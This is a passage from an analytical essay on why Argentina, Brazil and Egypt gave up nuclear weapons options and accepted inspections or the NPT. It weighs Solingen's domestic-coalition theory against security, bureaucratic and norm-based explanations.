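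For this reason Solingen denies that outward-looking coalitions simply sell their right to the bomb. She writes that "they perceive little inherent benefit in a policy of nuclear ambiguity". The loans, debt relief and export markets that follow help them keep their supporters and win new ones, but they would have wanted a smaller nuclear programme without these benefits. This is hard to confirm, because a government that receives a loan after accepting inspections looks the same whether or not it ever valued the option it gave up. The evidence has to come from what the government said and did about the programme before anyone offered it anything.

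Solingen calls her finding a pattern, not an infallible rule. China, for example, joined the world economy while resisting other international rules. She also expects that a strong outward-looking governing coalition can renounce the nuclear option quickly, while a weak one hesitates because its opponents accuse it of selling out to foreigners and it needs some of those opponents as partners.

*Nuclear Logics* restates the theory in terms of "models of political survival", the ways leaders hope to keep power. Some leaders rely on economic growth through global integration, others on self-sufficiency and nationalism. The book's nine case studies come from East Asia and the Middle East, so the argument about Argentina and Brazil rests mainly on Solingen's earlier work. Solingen grants in *Author's Response*, her reply to the book's reviewers, that the balance of power may matter more than domestic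 politics in some cases, but she argues that scholars who leave domestic politics out will overestimate the effect of everything else.

### Nuclear programmes and economic policy before 1980

Both countries had nuclear programmes long before 1980, and Solingen finds the same two coalitions competing over them. Juan Perón, who started Argentina's programme, drew support from protected firms and trade unions and rejected foreign loans and membership of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In the early 1950s he announced that Argentina had mastered nuclear fusion, relying on a false claim by the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter. After a coup removed Perón in 1955, the three armed services divided the state's industrial assets among themselves, and the navy protected the nuclear programme.

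The governments that tried to cut the nuclear programme also tried to open the economy. Arturo Frondizi's government accepted an IMF plan and let foreign companies exploit Argentine oil. Under General Jorge Videla's military government, José Martínez de Hoz, economy minister from 1976, attacked the state sector as bloated. Neither set of reforms lasted, and the navy kept the programme going.

The connection between economic and nuclear policy was more direct in Brazil. The government of Getúlio Vargas restricted foreign investment, and in 1952 it demanded nuclear know-how and equipment from the United States in exchange for any uranium or thorium. In 1954 Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who ran the national research council, tried to buy three uranium-enrichment centrifuges from West Germany. That year Café Filho succeeded Vargas and set out to attract foreign investors. He dismissed Alberto and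 gave the United States a two-year monopoly on uranium research and extraction in Brazil. The next president, Juscelino Kubitschek, had the support of Vargas's old coalition, and a parliamentary commission he appointed called for independent nuclear capabilities. Brazilian nuclear policy thus changed direction twice in a few years, each time along with economic policy. But these changes were also about how closely to work with Washington, so they do not show that economic interests alone determined nuclear policy.

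The generals who ruled both countries for much of the 1960s to the early 1980s are harder to classify. They kept protecting industry but also borrowed heavily abroad and promoted exports. They rejected the NPT as discriminatory and kept the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, from taking effect on their territory. Yet they neither built nuclear weapons nor threatened to. Solingen credits this restraint to the technocrats, industrialists and bankers who controlled economic policy and did not want to provoke foreign penalties. A mixed coalition is convenient for the theory, because the inward-looking part can account for the refusal of the treaties and the outward-looking part for the absence of a bomb.

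### Cooperation under the generals

Solingen wrote in 1994, before most of the official papers were available. In March 2012 a group of historians and political scientists questioned former diplomats and nuclear officials from both countries in Rio de Janeiro, after giving them about 200 pages of documents from the time. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler published the transcript in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015) and warn that the officials tended to describe cooperation as smoother than the documents show. Both governments cite the success of that cooperation when other countries press them to accept stricter inspections, so their former officials have a reason to describe it that way.

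The worst quarrel between Argentina and Brazil in the 1970s was over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil was building with Paraguay on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream from the Argentine border. Argentina contested Brazil's right to build it. Between 1967 and 1979 the two countries drafted four nuclear agreements, three on Brazil's initiative and one on Argentina's, and signed none of them. They settled the river dispute in 1979. In May 1980 General João Figueiredo made the first visit by a Brazilian president to Argentina in more than forty years, and the two governments signed their first agreement on nuclear cooperation.

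American policy gave Argentina and Brazil a common grievance. A 1978 law blocked transfers of nuclear technology to states outside the NPT that did not allow inspection of all their nuclear plants. The United States also persuaded West Germany to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from Brazil, and refused to sell Argentina the fuel it needed for a reactor it was exporting to Peru. Each government responded by speeding up its own enrichment work and hiding parts of it. Foreign penalties had reached both countries by the late 1970s, as Solingen says, but at first they made the generals more determined to be self-sufficient.

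The penalties also drew the two nuclear establishments together. Carlos Castro Madero and Hervásio Carvalho, the heads of the two atomic energy commissions, already knew each other from the IAEA's board of governors, and many of their scientists had met in doctoral programmes in Europe and the United States. According to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015), neither country's scientists ever seriously believed that the other side was moving towards a weapon.

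The idea of mutual inspections came from an American congressman, Paul Findley, who took it to Buenos Aires and Brasília in August 1977. He argued that inspections might ease suspicion abroad even if both countries stayed outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the plan at once. Argentine officials liked it and repeatedly proposed versions of it to Brazil over the following years. American diplomats later supported it, after tough bargaining had failed and the Central Intelligence Agency had begun to report that neither country was working on a weapon.

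### Alfonsín, Sarney and the secret plants

In 1983 Argentina's military government told Brazil, and then the public, that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter atoms cross slightly faster.

Raúl Alfonsín became president that December, after the generals had lost the Falklands War and given up power. He wanted closer relations with Brazil to end Argentina's isolation and to strengthen his position against the armed forces. Brazil, still under military rule, was more cautious. In 1984 Roberto Abdenur, an official on the Brazilian foreign minister's staff, suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions, even for peaceful purposes. Argentina welcomed the idea, but nobody else in the Brazilian government would support it, and the foreign ministry had to withdraw it.

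Alfonsín proposed a system of mutual inspections in March 1985, as civilians were taking power in Brazil. The new Brazilian president, José Sarney, turned it down but agreed to a joint working group. The two met at the Iguazu Falls that November and declared that their nuclear programmes would serve only peaceful purposes.

Sarney did not control all of Brazil's nuclear work. The army, navy and air force each had their own nuclear laboratories, with their own staff and money, in what Brazilians called the "parallel programme". The navy wanted reactors for submarines and argued against building weapons. In the mid-1980s it came out that the military had dug shafts at Cachimbo that looked like a nuclear test site, and the government went on denying this until 1990. Spektor writes that Argentine officials had known about the site but chose not to let it stop the talks. They also knew that the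 three services were competing for small budgets and that the programme had no overall plan.

In 1987 Brazil announced that it too could enrich uranium, using centrifuges, and Sarney informed Alfonsín beforehand in a personal letter. That July Alfonsín showed Sarney the Pilcaniyeu plant, which Argentina had never opened to the public. In April 1988 Sarney took Alfonsín to the enrichment plant at Iperó, near São Paulo, and that November Sarney visited Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza. International inspectors had no access to Pilcaniyeu or Iperó at the time. The working group became a permanent commission, and Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes.

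### The 1990 declaration, the joint agency and the NPT

Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor won the presidential elections of 1989 in Argentina and Brazil, both on promises to stop inflation. They extended the nuclear cooperation of their predecessors, which some foreign observers had feared they would abandon. In November 1990 the two presidents explicitly renounced nuclear weapons, which neither country had done before, and agreed on a common system for recording and checking all their nuclear material.

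In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run their joint inspection system, with Brazilian inspectors checking Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors checking Brazilian ones. That December the two governments and ABACC signed an agreement that let the IAEA inspect both countries as well. Both countries had accepted international checks on all their nuclear material while still refusing to join the NPT.

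Menem and Collor carried out drastic economic reforms at the same time. Menem balanced the budget, sold state companies and attracted much foreign investment. He also transferred the nuclear programme from the navy, which had controlled it for more than 35 years, to a planning director whose main aim was to privatize it. Advisers from large Argentine companies and joint ventures helped his government neutralize the most sensitive plants. Collor opened Brazil's economy and closed the presumed nuclear test site.

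Collor resigned in 1992 over a corruption scandal. His successor, Itamar Franco, courted nationalists and military officers, attacked the international lenders and defended Brazil's sovereignty in nuclear matters. The lower house of parliament approved the inspection agreements anyway in late 1993, under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries. Solingen suggested that Brazil kept refusing to join the NPT as a concession to the nationalists.

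The Treaty of Tlatelolco took effect in both countries in 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995, as Solingen had expected from Menem's statements, and Brazil joined in 1998 under President Fernando Henrique Cardoso. Joining added little to what they had already accepted in 1990 and 1991. In her reply to reviewers, Solingen argues that in cases like these, a state's reasons for deciding against the bomb before it joined the NPT may also explain why it keeps to the treaty, and that scholars who ignore those reasons will give the treaty too much credit.

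### Whether economic reform came first

Solingen's evidence on timing is strongest for 1990 and 1991. Argentina's nuclear programme had survived every reforming minister since the 1950s, and it lost its protection only when a government committed to open markets was firmly in control. In Brazil, Collor's reforms came just before the declaration. She adds that no fence-sitter ever endorsed a regional ban on nuclear weapons under a nationalist coalition.

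The years before 1990 fit this explanation less well. Solingen describes Sarney's economic policy as a mixture of nationalism and populism, and in 1987 Brazil suspended payments on its foreign debt. That year Sarney also wrote to Alfonsín about Brazil's enrichment and became the first Brazilian president to visit Pilcaniyeu. Brazil's nuclear relations with Argentina were therefore improving rapidly while its relations with foreign lenders were at their worst.

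Solingen accepts that cooperation began in 1980 and grew under Alfonsín and Sarney, but she sees no real breakthrough before 1990. Mallea and colleagues give the earlier period more weight. They note that Alfonsín's government proposed mutual inspections years before Menem took office, and they list Solingen's article among the works that focus on Menem and Collor. In her dissertation, Pereira (2017) also finds a gradual change, with military men dominating the talks from 1979 to 1982, civilians gaining influence from 1983 to 1988, and civilians ending the remaining mistrust from 1988 to 1991 by setting up permanent institutions.

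Both views can be right, because the first period produced visits that a president could cancel at will, while the second produced the agreements of 1990 and 1991, which gave inspectors legal rights and outlasted Collor. Solingen's theory is about commitments like these agreements, and neither country made any until it had an outward-looking government. Her theory does not explain why the plan for inspections already existed by then, or why officials on both sides trusted each other enough to accept it.

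The archives and interviews support her account of how economic interests work. In the 1980s the finance ministries of both countries argued that the nuclear programmes held back growth by using up money and by raising foreign suspicions that discouraged investment. Mallea and colleagues report that this argument mattered to the Brazilian lawmakers who wrote the peaceful-purposes clause into the 1988 constitution. This is direct evidence that people wanted nuclear restraint for the sake of foreign capital before Collor's election.

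The presidents also used nuclear policy against rivals at home, as Solingen's theory predicts, but the rivals were military officers and the aim was civilian control. Alfonsín wanted international commitments that would help him bring the armed forces under control. Sarney had become president only because Tancredo Neves, the president-elect, died before taking office, and parts of the military were working to weaken Sarney. He used his personal connection with Alfonsín to strengthen his authority at home, including over the nuclear programme. Even Figueiredo, a general, used the opening to Argentina to show his fellow officers that Brazil would return to civilian rule.

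Former officials told the interviewers that cooperation might not have gone so far or so fast if Neves had lived, since he was more suspicious of Argentina and less interested in foreign affairs. If they are right, his death sped up cooperation even though the same groups still supported the government. This is weak evidence, because they were guessing about events that never happened, but it suggests that a coalition leaves its leader a good deal of choice.

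An economic crisis could also have caused both the reforms and the nuclear restraint. Both states were short of money throughout the 1980s, and Spektor thinks nuclear policy could change only because the military and the nuclear sector accepted this. Voters chose Menem and Collor because of inflation. A bankrupt state may cut an expensive programme whatever the government's supporters think of foreign trade. But poverty alone would explain smaller programmes better than it explains inspections, since a government can close a laboratory without letting its neighbour look inside.

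Outside pressure is another possible cause. Solingen argues that it cannot explain the timing, because the superpowers pressed fence-sitters throughout the Cold War and only some of them gave in. This is hard to reconcile with her own claim that the economic penalties for nuclear ambiguity date only from the 1970s. Pressure on Argentina and Brazil grew. The US Congress seriously debated sanctions against both in the early 1980s, and by 1990 the international rules were stricter and the Cold War was ending. Menem and Collor therefore faced more outside pressure than the generals had, and they also had different supporters. The two presidents took office within a year of each other and signed the same agreements, so their countries provide little more evidence on this point than a single country would.

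### Hymans on Argentina

If Hymans is right that Argentina never had a weapons programme, it had none to give up in 1990. Many outsiders had believed it had one, because it had refused to join the NPT, secretly built an enrichment plant and worked on reprocessing.

In Hymans's scheme, the same behaviour is typical of a sportsmanlike nationalist, which is how he classified Whitlam. Pride makes such a leader want advanced nuclear technology and resent the NPT, but he has no strong wish for the bomb because he does not fear an enemy.

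Later research mostly supports this reading. According to Spektor, Argentines discussed their nuclear programme in terms of technological development and its benefits for other industries. Mallea and colleagues, citing Hymans, write that the advocates of a bomb were few and isolated, and never gained political support. The evidence on Brazil is less clear. Some officers there wanted the bomb, and the shafts at Cachimbo are hard to explain as part of a peaceful programme. Spektor's evidence suggests that the parallel programme aimed only at low-level enrichment, which is not enough for a weapon, but he notes that documents about it are scarce.

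Solingen set out to explain why states accept binding limits and inspections, not why they want weapons, so her theory can still apply to Argentina even if the country never wanted the bomb. By 1983 Argentina could enrich uranium in a plant closed to foreign inspection. In 1990 it gave up the option of using that ability to make a weapon, even if no Argentine government had planned to do so.

Hymans's reading is more damaging to Solingen's claim that outward-looking coalitions see little value in the bomb, because in Argentina the inward-looking coalitions apparently did not want it either. The two sides quarrelled over the nuclear industry's cost and its independence from foreign suppliers, and the reformers who won in 1990 gave up something their opponents valued for reasons other than the bomb.

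Hymans's theory does not easily explain why Menem joined the nonproliferation regime, since sportsmanlike nationalists should have kept resisting it. Hymans could reply that Menem saw Argentina differently from his predecessors, but the evidence for that would have to come from Menem's speeches, not his nuclear policy. Solingen's explanation does not require a change in outlook, and it fits what Menem did to other state enterprises in the same years. Solingen better explains why Argentina stopped refusing inspectors, although Hymans better explains why it built no bomb.

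### How dangerous the rivalry was

Scholars who focus on security disagree about how much Argentina and Brazil feared each other. Spektor describes one group, represented by João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, that sees a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself alarm its neighbour into doing the same. In their view, each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other. Argentina then came close to war with Chile in 1978, lost a war against Britain in 1982 and fell behind Brazil economically, so it sought an agreement that would bind its stronger neighbour.

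The near-war with Chile fits this account because it came shortly before Argentina settled the river dispute. The Falklands defeat came too late to explain how cooperation began, since the two countries had signed their first nuclear agreement two years earlier. Mallea and colleagues also stress that Brazil's rulers felt weak because of growing foreign debt, rising prices and unrest at home, and feared that the fall of the Argentine generals might encourage Brazilians to demand an end to military rule too.

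The other group includes James Doyle, who writes that the two countries' security concerns about each other "were never overriding". Much supports this view. Argentina had more urgent enemies, both countries resented the United States more than they feared each other's reactors, and each warned the other before announcing that it could enrich uranium. But it would be too strong to say they were never serious enemies, since each army had plans for a war with the other. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, who worked for Brazil's foreign minister in the 1970s, recalled that officers learned in training to regard Argentina as the most likely opponent. Oscar Camilión, then Argentina's ambassador in Brasília, remembered a deep lack of trust. Still, neither side believed the other was close to a bomb.

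Solingen doubts that a theory of military threats helps much in explaining Argentina and Brazil, even as a first approximation. A low threat explains why neither built a weapon, but the threat was also low in the 1970s, when both refused inspections and worked on enrichment in secret, so it cannot explain why they changed policy around 1990.

The low threat makes this an easy case for her theory. Menem and Collor gave up an option their countries hardly needed, so their decisions do not show what an outward-looking government would do if it faced a dangerous neighbour.

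## Egypt from 1954 to 1981

Egypt had far more reason to want the bomb than Argentina or Brazil did. It fought Israel in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, and by most accounts Israel had its first nuclear weapons by the 1967 war. Egypt had no American promise of protection. Yet its efforts to get a weapon faded while Israel was building its arsenal, and in February 1981 President Anwar Sadat ratified the NPT although Israel had not joined. If external threats alone decided whether states pursued the bomb, Egypt should have kept trying.

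Egypt stopped seeking a weapon about ten years before it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the two events may have different causes. Motives are harder to establish for Egypt than for Sweden or Switzerland because few Egyptian documents on nuclear decisions are available. Walsh (2001), in *Bombs Unbuilt*, relied on American and British archives and on interviews with Egyptian officials, some conducted forty years after the events.

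### The atomic agency and the Soviet reactor

Gamal Abdel Nasser and fellow army officers overthrew the Egyptian monarchy in 1952, and he became president in 1954. The next year his government founded the Atomic Energy Establishment (AEE) on the initiative of the cabinet secretary, Ibrahim Hilmy Abdel Rahman. Nasser supported it because he thought Egypt had missed the ages of steam and electricity and should not miss the atomic age. The agency began with six rooms and fewer than twenty staff.

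Rahman recalled that in 1954 foreign experts, mostly Germans, offered to help the army set up a nuclear weapons programme. The government refused because it wanted Egyptians to run any such programme. When Rahman was organizing the AEE, he asked the army officer and the intelligence officer on its five-member council whether the AEE should work towards weapons or peaceful uses. Their superiors answered that it should concentrate on peaceful uses for the time being but keep a military option open.

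Foreign governments supplied most of what the agency needed. The Soviet Union agreed in 1956 to train Egyptian scientists and in 1958 to build a research reactor at Inshas, near Cairo, which started up in 1961. The two-megawatt reactor was too small to make a significant amount of weapons-grade material, and the Soviet Union controlled the disposal of its spent fuel, according to *Nuclear Weapons Program*, a country profile by the Federation of American Scientists. Egypt also asked for laboratories where it could practise reprocessing, but Moscow replied that the country was not technically ready. Rahman suspected that Soviet officials were really worried that Egypt would build a bomb. Walsh thinks they had reason to worry, since Rahman wanted the laboratories partly because they would have let Egypt pursue one.

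### Nasser's search for a weapon after Dimona

In 1959 an Egyptian physicist at the Argonne laboratory in the United States warned his government that four Israeli scientists were working in the laboratory's classified plutonium group. By then, Egyptian aircraft had photographed a construction site at Dimona, in Israel's Negev desert. On 21 December 1960 the Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, confirmed that Israel was building a reactor there and said it was for peaceful research. Two days later Nasser said in a speech that an Israeli bomb would mean war, and that Egypt would get one too "at any price".

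Nasser did not act as if he meant this. He promoted the AEE's director, Salah Hedayat, a former ordnance officer, to head a new ministry of science, which put all the nuclear institutions under one man. But the agency went on with the projects it had already planned, such as prospecting for uranium, making heavy water and, above all, buying a large reactor. West German experts visited Cairo in January 1961, a few weeks after Ben-Gurion's announcement, and submitted a proposal for a power reactor, but in July their government was still waiting for a reply. Egypt wanted a type that ran on natural uranium and heavy water, as the Swedish reactors did, and was a good source of plutonium.

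Hedayat's ambitions went beyond the agency's official plans. *Egypt's Nuclear Deal with Russia* (2018), a paper from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, describes his efforts to obtain a reactor to produce plutonium and a plant to reprocess its fuel. In a 1995 interview, he confirmed that Egypt had launched a military nuclear programme. Walsh, who also interviewed him that year, found that the AEE did no official work on bombs, although some scientists worked on them independently and most of the staff thought Egypt should match Israel. The two accounts are compatible if Hedayat meant an attempt to acquire the means to make a weapon. Walsh finds that Nasser never fully committed his government even to that attempt.

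Under Nasser, Egypt also reportedly asked the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons in 1965 and China in 1967, but both refused, according to *Egypt's Nuclear Program* (Gregory, 1995). Nasser was more cautious in public, saying in July 1965 that Egypt had no intention of developing a nuclear capability. That October, however, his confidant Mohamed Heikal, a leading journalist, argued for one in his weekly column.

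The plans for a large reactor failed in the same years. Egypt had reportedly reached an agreement with the German company Siemens, but cancelled it in 1965 after breaking off relations with West Germany over the sale of German tanks to Israel. At the end of that year it invited bids for a 150-megawatt plant at Borg el-Arab, near Alexandria, officially to desalinate seawater. In *Egypt*, a 1982 chapter on the country's nuclear power plans, Selim reports that American and West German companies offered to build it for 50 to 70 million dollars. Egypt's relations with the West were by then so poor that Western banks would not lend it the money.

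Nasser also had more urgent problems. He sent troops to Yemen's civil war in 1962, and eventually as much as a third of the Egyptian army was fighting there. At home, Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer controlled the armed forces and the police, and Nasser backed down whenever Amer's supporters began to organize a coup. Walsh thinks Nasser took the nuclear question more seriously again in 1965 and 1966, as Israel's progress became clearer. By then the economy was weakening and Hedayat had left his post after internal quarrels.

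### The 1967 defeat and a treaty without ratification

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt in six days and occupied the Sinai peninsula. FAS dates the end of Egypt's nuclear ambitions to this defeat, while other accounts put it as late as 1973. The later date fits better, because Egypt kept seeking nuclear help from abroad after the war. Selim describes a letter in which Nasser reminded the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, of a promise to share nuclear knowledge with Asian and African countries. Nasser also sent a delegation from the atomic agency, but Zhou advised the Egyptians to do the work themselves. In 1970 Egypt signed an agreement with India that covered research on heavy water and nuclear fuel, but received very little from it.

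Hedayat meanwhile proposed that his own engineering firm plan a plutonium reactor and a reprocessing plant. He thought a private firm would attract less attention abroad and be less affected by political changes. Nasser and Amer reportedly supported the idea, but the project needed Libyan money, and by the early 1970s Egypt and Libya distrusted each other too much for Libya to provide it.

Egypt signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened, but refused to ratify it until Israel joined. Refusing kept Egypt legally free to build a bomb and gave it something to offer in exchange for an Israeli signature. But Egypt had little leverage, because it had no practical way of making a bomb, so Israel risked little by letting it stay outside the treaty.

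Sadat became president after Nasser's death in 1970. In October 1973 he attacked the Israeli forces in Sinai, and after the war he turned to the United States. In 1974 he began an economic opening, or *infitah*, which invited private and foreign investors into an economy that Nasser had largely nationalized. The same year Egypt supported Iran's proposal at the United Nations for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

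Egypt also began talks with the United States in 1974 to buy two power reactors for about 1.2 billion dollars. The American terms ruled out any nuclear explosive, put the plants under international safeguards, and required Egypt to have any plutonium from the reactors reprocessed and stored abroad. The two governments initialled an agreement in August 1976.

Sadat remained interested in what such plants might make possible. In 1975 he founded a Higher Council for Nuclear Energy, chaired it himself and ordered officials to speed up the reactor programme. Selim thinks Sadat was mainly responding to Israeli hints about using a nuclear bomb in a future war. He takes the timing as a sign that Egypt's leaders saw the reactors as a potential source of weapons. But the American terms would have denied Egypt the plutonium, so Sadat could have gained expertise at most.

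The agreement stalled when Egypt refused to allow inspection of all its plants, as the American law of 1978 required. France had also initialled an agreement to sell Egypt a reactor, but hesitated to complete the sale, mainly because Egypt had not ratified the NPT.

### Ratification in February 1981

Sadat signed a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979. Israel agreed to return Sinai in stages, the last in April 1982, and Egypt became one of the largest recipients of American aid. Israel still did not join the NPT, which Egypt had made a condition of its own ratification.

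By then, Egyptian planners had concluded that the country needed nuclear power. They expected it to use 105 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2000, of which dams could supply only 16 billion. Generating the rest from oil would take all the oil Egypt produced. Around 1980 the People's Assembly, Egypt's parliament, recommended starting a nuclear power programme and signing whatever international agreements it required. Selim writes that officials, who believed Israel already had a bomb, had spent almost five years weighing the reactors against the freedom to build one.

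The foreign minister could also point to a 1980 UN General Assembly resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, the first on the subject to be adopted by consensus, with Israel taking part. The diplomat Mohamed Shaker, whom Gregory quotes, later gave this resolution and Egypt's plans for nuclear power as the two reasons for ratifying. The resolution did not commit Israel to any specific action, but it let the Egyptian government claim that Israel had accepted the principle.

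Opposition was strong when parliament debated the treaty in February 1981. The Socialist Labour Party argued that Egypt did not urgently need nuclear energy and should ratify only if Israel did. The foreign minister replied that Egypt could always withdraw if its security came under a credible threat. Ibrahim Nafie, editor of the state-controlled newspaper Al-Ahram, wrote that ratification would "reinforce the nuclear option for Egypt in the future", because the treaty would bring in technology and Egypt could later withdraw.

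Parliament quickly approved ratification, and France immediately signed a protocol for two 1,000-megawatt reactors. The United States signed a cooperation agreement in June, and West Germany initialled one in September. The government planned eight reactors by 2000, at a cost of 12 to 15 billion dollars.

### Why the search for a weapon ended

Walsh used 132 nuclear decisions and outcomes in Australia and Egypt to test fifteen explanations of why so few states have the bomb. Explanations based on threats, resources and norms did poorly, while those based on bureaucratic politics and international agreements did well. In Egypt, the people who wanted a weapon were in a weak position to get one. The AEE was new and small, and its leadership kept changing. Hedayat became its chairman in December 1963, but five months later the government placed the agency under a deputy prime minister, and afterwards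 under Amer. Selim counts four ministries and academies that oversaw the agency in the fifteen years to 1981.

This weakness was partly Nasser's own doing, since a president who badly wanted the bomb could have protected the people working on it. Gregory compares Egypt with India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iraq, where political leaders personally took the lead in nuclear development. Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto asked the rich Arab oil states to pay for a bomb, but Nasser is not known to have done so. Nasser backed a crash programme to build missiles with German help. It produced about a hundred missiles, but none entered service, and Egypt cancelled it before the 1967 war. So he could find money and foreign experts for a weapon when he chose to, but he never did as much for the bomb.

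A lack of money and foreign suppliers hindered Egypt's nuclear program more after 1965 than before. Gregory concludes that restraint by suppliers thwarted Egypt's attempts to get nuclear weapons and the technology to make them in the 1960s and 1970s. The Soviet and Chinese refusals support this, as does the shortage of credit for the Borg el-Arab reactor. But in 1961 West Germany had offered Egypt the kind of reactor it wanted, and Cairo left the offer unanswered for months. Walsh notes other generous offers that Nasser's government did not fully use. Pakistan and other countries that suppliers refused found ways to continue their programs. Scarcity made Nasser's early hesitation harder to recover from but does not explain it.

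The security model is weakest at explaining the years from 1967 to 1973. Egypt had just lost a war and part of its territory to a neighbour that was acquiring nuclear weapons. Solingen writes that guarantees of protection played no role in Egypt's later decision to give up its ambiguous nuclear position. There were rumours that the Soviet Union had promised to respond if Israel threatened Egypt with nuclear weapons, but nobody has confirmed them. Even if Moscow did make this promise, Nasser's approaches to China suggest that he did not rely on it.

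There was a good security argument for Egypt to spend money on tanks and air defence before a bomb. Its main problem was recovering Sinai, which its leaders wanted back within a few years, and a bomb would have taken far longer. A reactor suitable for making plutonium would also have been an obvious target for Israeli aircraft. The 1973 war showed that Egypt could attack Israeli forces in occupied territory and gain politically without nuclear weapons of its own. But this argument does not explain why Egypt let its nuclear option lapse almost completely, or why it had done so little between 1961 and 1967, when it had more money and more foreign offers.

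Hymans did not include Egypt among his four countries, but Nasser looks like a difficult case for his theory. Nasser saw Israel as a dangerous enemy and was intensely proud of Egypt, so he seems to fit the oppositional nationalist type that should want the bomb and decide quickly. Hymans might answer that Nasser lacked control over the state because Amer controlled the armed forces. But Nasser controlled the atomic agency's leadership for most of the period, and the German offer did not depend on the army. A proper test would require scoring Nasser's speeches by the same rules Hymans used for other leaders.

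There is little sign that a norm stopped Nasser. In the early 1960s he told an American official, Robert Komer, that Egypt had two installations for biological weapons because Israel had one laboratory, and he implied that Egypt was moving towards military uses of nuclear energy for the same reason. Egyptian forces also used chemical weapons in Yemen. Walsh reasons in his chapters on Australia that if norms explain why a state has no bomb, the state should also avoid chemical and biological weapons. Egypt would fail that test. The test is strict, because a government may regard nuclear weapons as a special case, but Nasser's requests to Moscow and Beijing show that he was willing to accept nuclear weapons as well.

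### Why Sadat ratified

By 1981 Egypt had no weapons programme to give up. Ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty meant making a legal promise not to build nuclear weapons, accepting international inspection of all its nuclear material, and losing a bargaining position against Israel. An explanation of Sadat's decision must therefore account for why he accepted these consequences when he did.

Access to reactors best fits the timing of Egypt's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was an inducement, since American and French suppliers both demanded ratification and the power programme could not go ahead without them. New agreements followed within months. The peace treaty and American aid made this bargain possible by turning the United States from an opponent into a supplier, but they explain the timing less well, because Sadat did not ratify until almost two years after making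 peace. There is also no good evidence that the United States made its aid or the return of Sinai depend on ratification.

Selim thinks Egypt's leaders also expected the treaty to bring them technology and materials that could eventually redress the balance with Israel. On that view, Sadat chose a slow but legal way to keep open the option of building a bomb. Nafie's article and the foreign minister's remark about withdrawal support this reading, but both men were defending an unpopular treaty against nationalist critics and had reason to understate the sacrifice. The government later also accepted terms that kept sensitive work outside Egypt, which would be odd if its main purpose had been a bomb.

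Solingen contrasts the coalitions behind the two presidents. Nasser relied on state enterprises, protected industry and the armed forces, and blamed foreign powers for many of Egypt's difficulties. Sadat sought support from people who stood to gain from foreign investment, Western loans and American aid. Her theory predicts that Nasser's kind of government would refuse binding nuclear commitments and that Sadat's would accept them. The strongest evidence for her theory is that Egypt first backed a regional ban on nuclear weapons in 1974, the year Sadat opened the economy. Sadat also had more to lose than Nasser from a quarrel with Western governments about the NPT.

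Solingen's account fits the seven years between the opening and ratification less well. In that time Sadat revived the nuclear programme, partly in response to Israel's bomb, and refused American inspection of all Egypt's plants. Solingen could say that the coalition behind the opening was still too weak to overrule its critics, since she expects weak reformers to hesitate. But her account of Argentina, where Menem used economic reform to cut the nuclear industry, would suggest that reform and the nuclear programme would conflict in Egypt too. Instead Sadat expanded the programme and used the opening to the West to buy a nuclear industry. Selim points out that the state alone planned, financed and managed the programme, despite the policy of encouraging private business.

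An explanation in Rublee's terms would start with the treaty's social benefits. The treaty let Egypt challenge Israel's arsenal as a breach of a rule that almost every other state accepted, and present itself as the region's leader on disarmament. A bomb programme would have ruined that role. According to Ploughshares' *Egypt's Nuclear Dimension*, Shaker and other Egyptians had helped negotiate the treaty and put it into practice, so the government had experienced diplomats for this role.

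Persuasion, in Rublee's sense, is hard to find in the record. Egypt's leaders offered to give up the right to the bomb only if Israel did the same, and they reassured parliament that Egypt could leave the treaty. They would have done neither if they had come to think the bomb illegitimate for Egypt. Social conformity is more plausible, because staying outside the treaty made it harder for Egypt to criticize Israel for doing the same. Egyptian officials may have believed in disarmament and also found it useful. The norm seems to have mattered most by making ratification respectable, much as Sagan argued for Ukraine. Sadat could present ratification, which was a condition for buying reactors, as part of a campaign against Israel's weapons.

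Egypt stayed in the treaty even though it did not get the reactors it sought, which is the best evidence that it wanted more than reactors. In 1983 the government invited bids for two large units at El Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast. The American Export-Import Bank doubted that Egypt could repay and refused the financing that American bidders had counted on. Public worry about safety grew after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and Egypt cancelled the tender in 1987. Egypt had therefore not received from suppliers the main benefit that Selim and Gregory associate with ratification. By then, however, it had other reasons to stay in the treaty, including American aid and the difficulty of explaining a withdrawal.

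### Safeguards, reactors and the regional zone since 1981

Egypt's record as a treaty member is mostly good. The Heritage Foundation's *Egypt's Nuclear Option*, a critical opinion article, reported that Egypt had left some activities out of its first declaration to the IAEA in 1982 and had not reported some later work. In February 2005 the agency's director general, the Egyptian Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and several small experiments. He called these failures a matter of concern but did not conclude that Egypt had a weapons programme. The quantities were small, and poor record-keeping explains the episode at least as well as hedging does.

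Gregory finds that money, safety worries and presidents' lack of commitment held back Egypt's nuclear power plans more than export controls did. In 1992 President Hosni Mubarak refused to build a network of nuclear plants because he did not want to leave Egyptians with the debt. This history casts doubt on the view of some Egyptian scientists that the NPT is to blame for the weakness of the whole nuclear sector. *Egypt Rethinks Its Nuclear Program*, from MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media, cites a 2001 book by leading Egyptian nuclear scientists that calls joining the treaty "the worst blow" to the programme.

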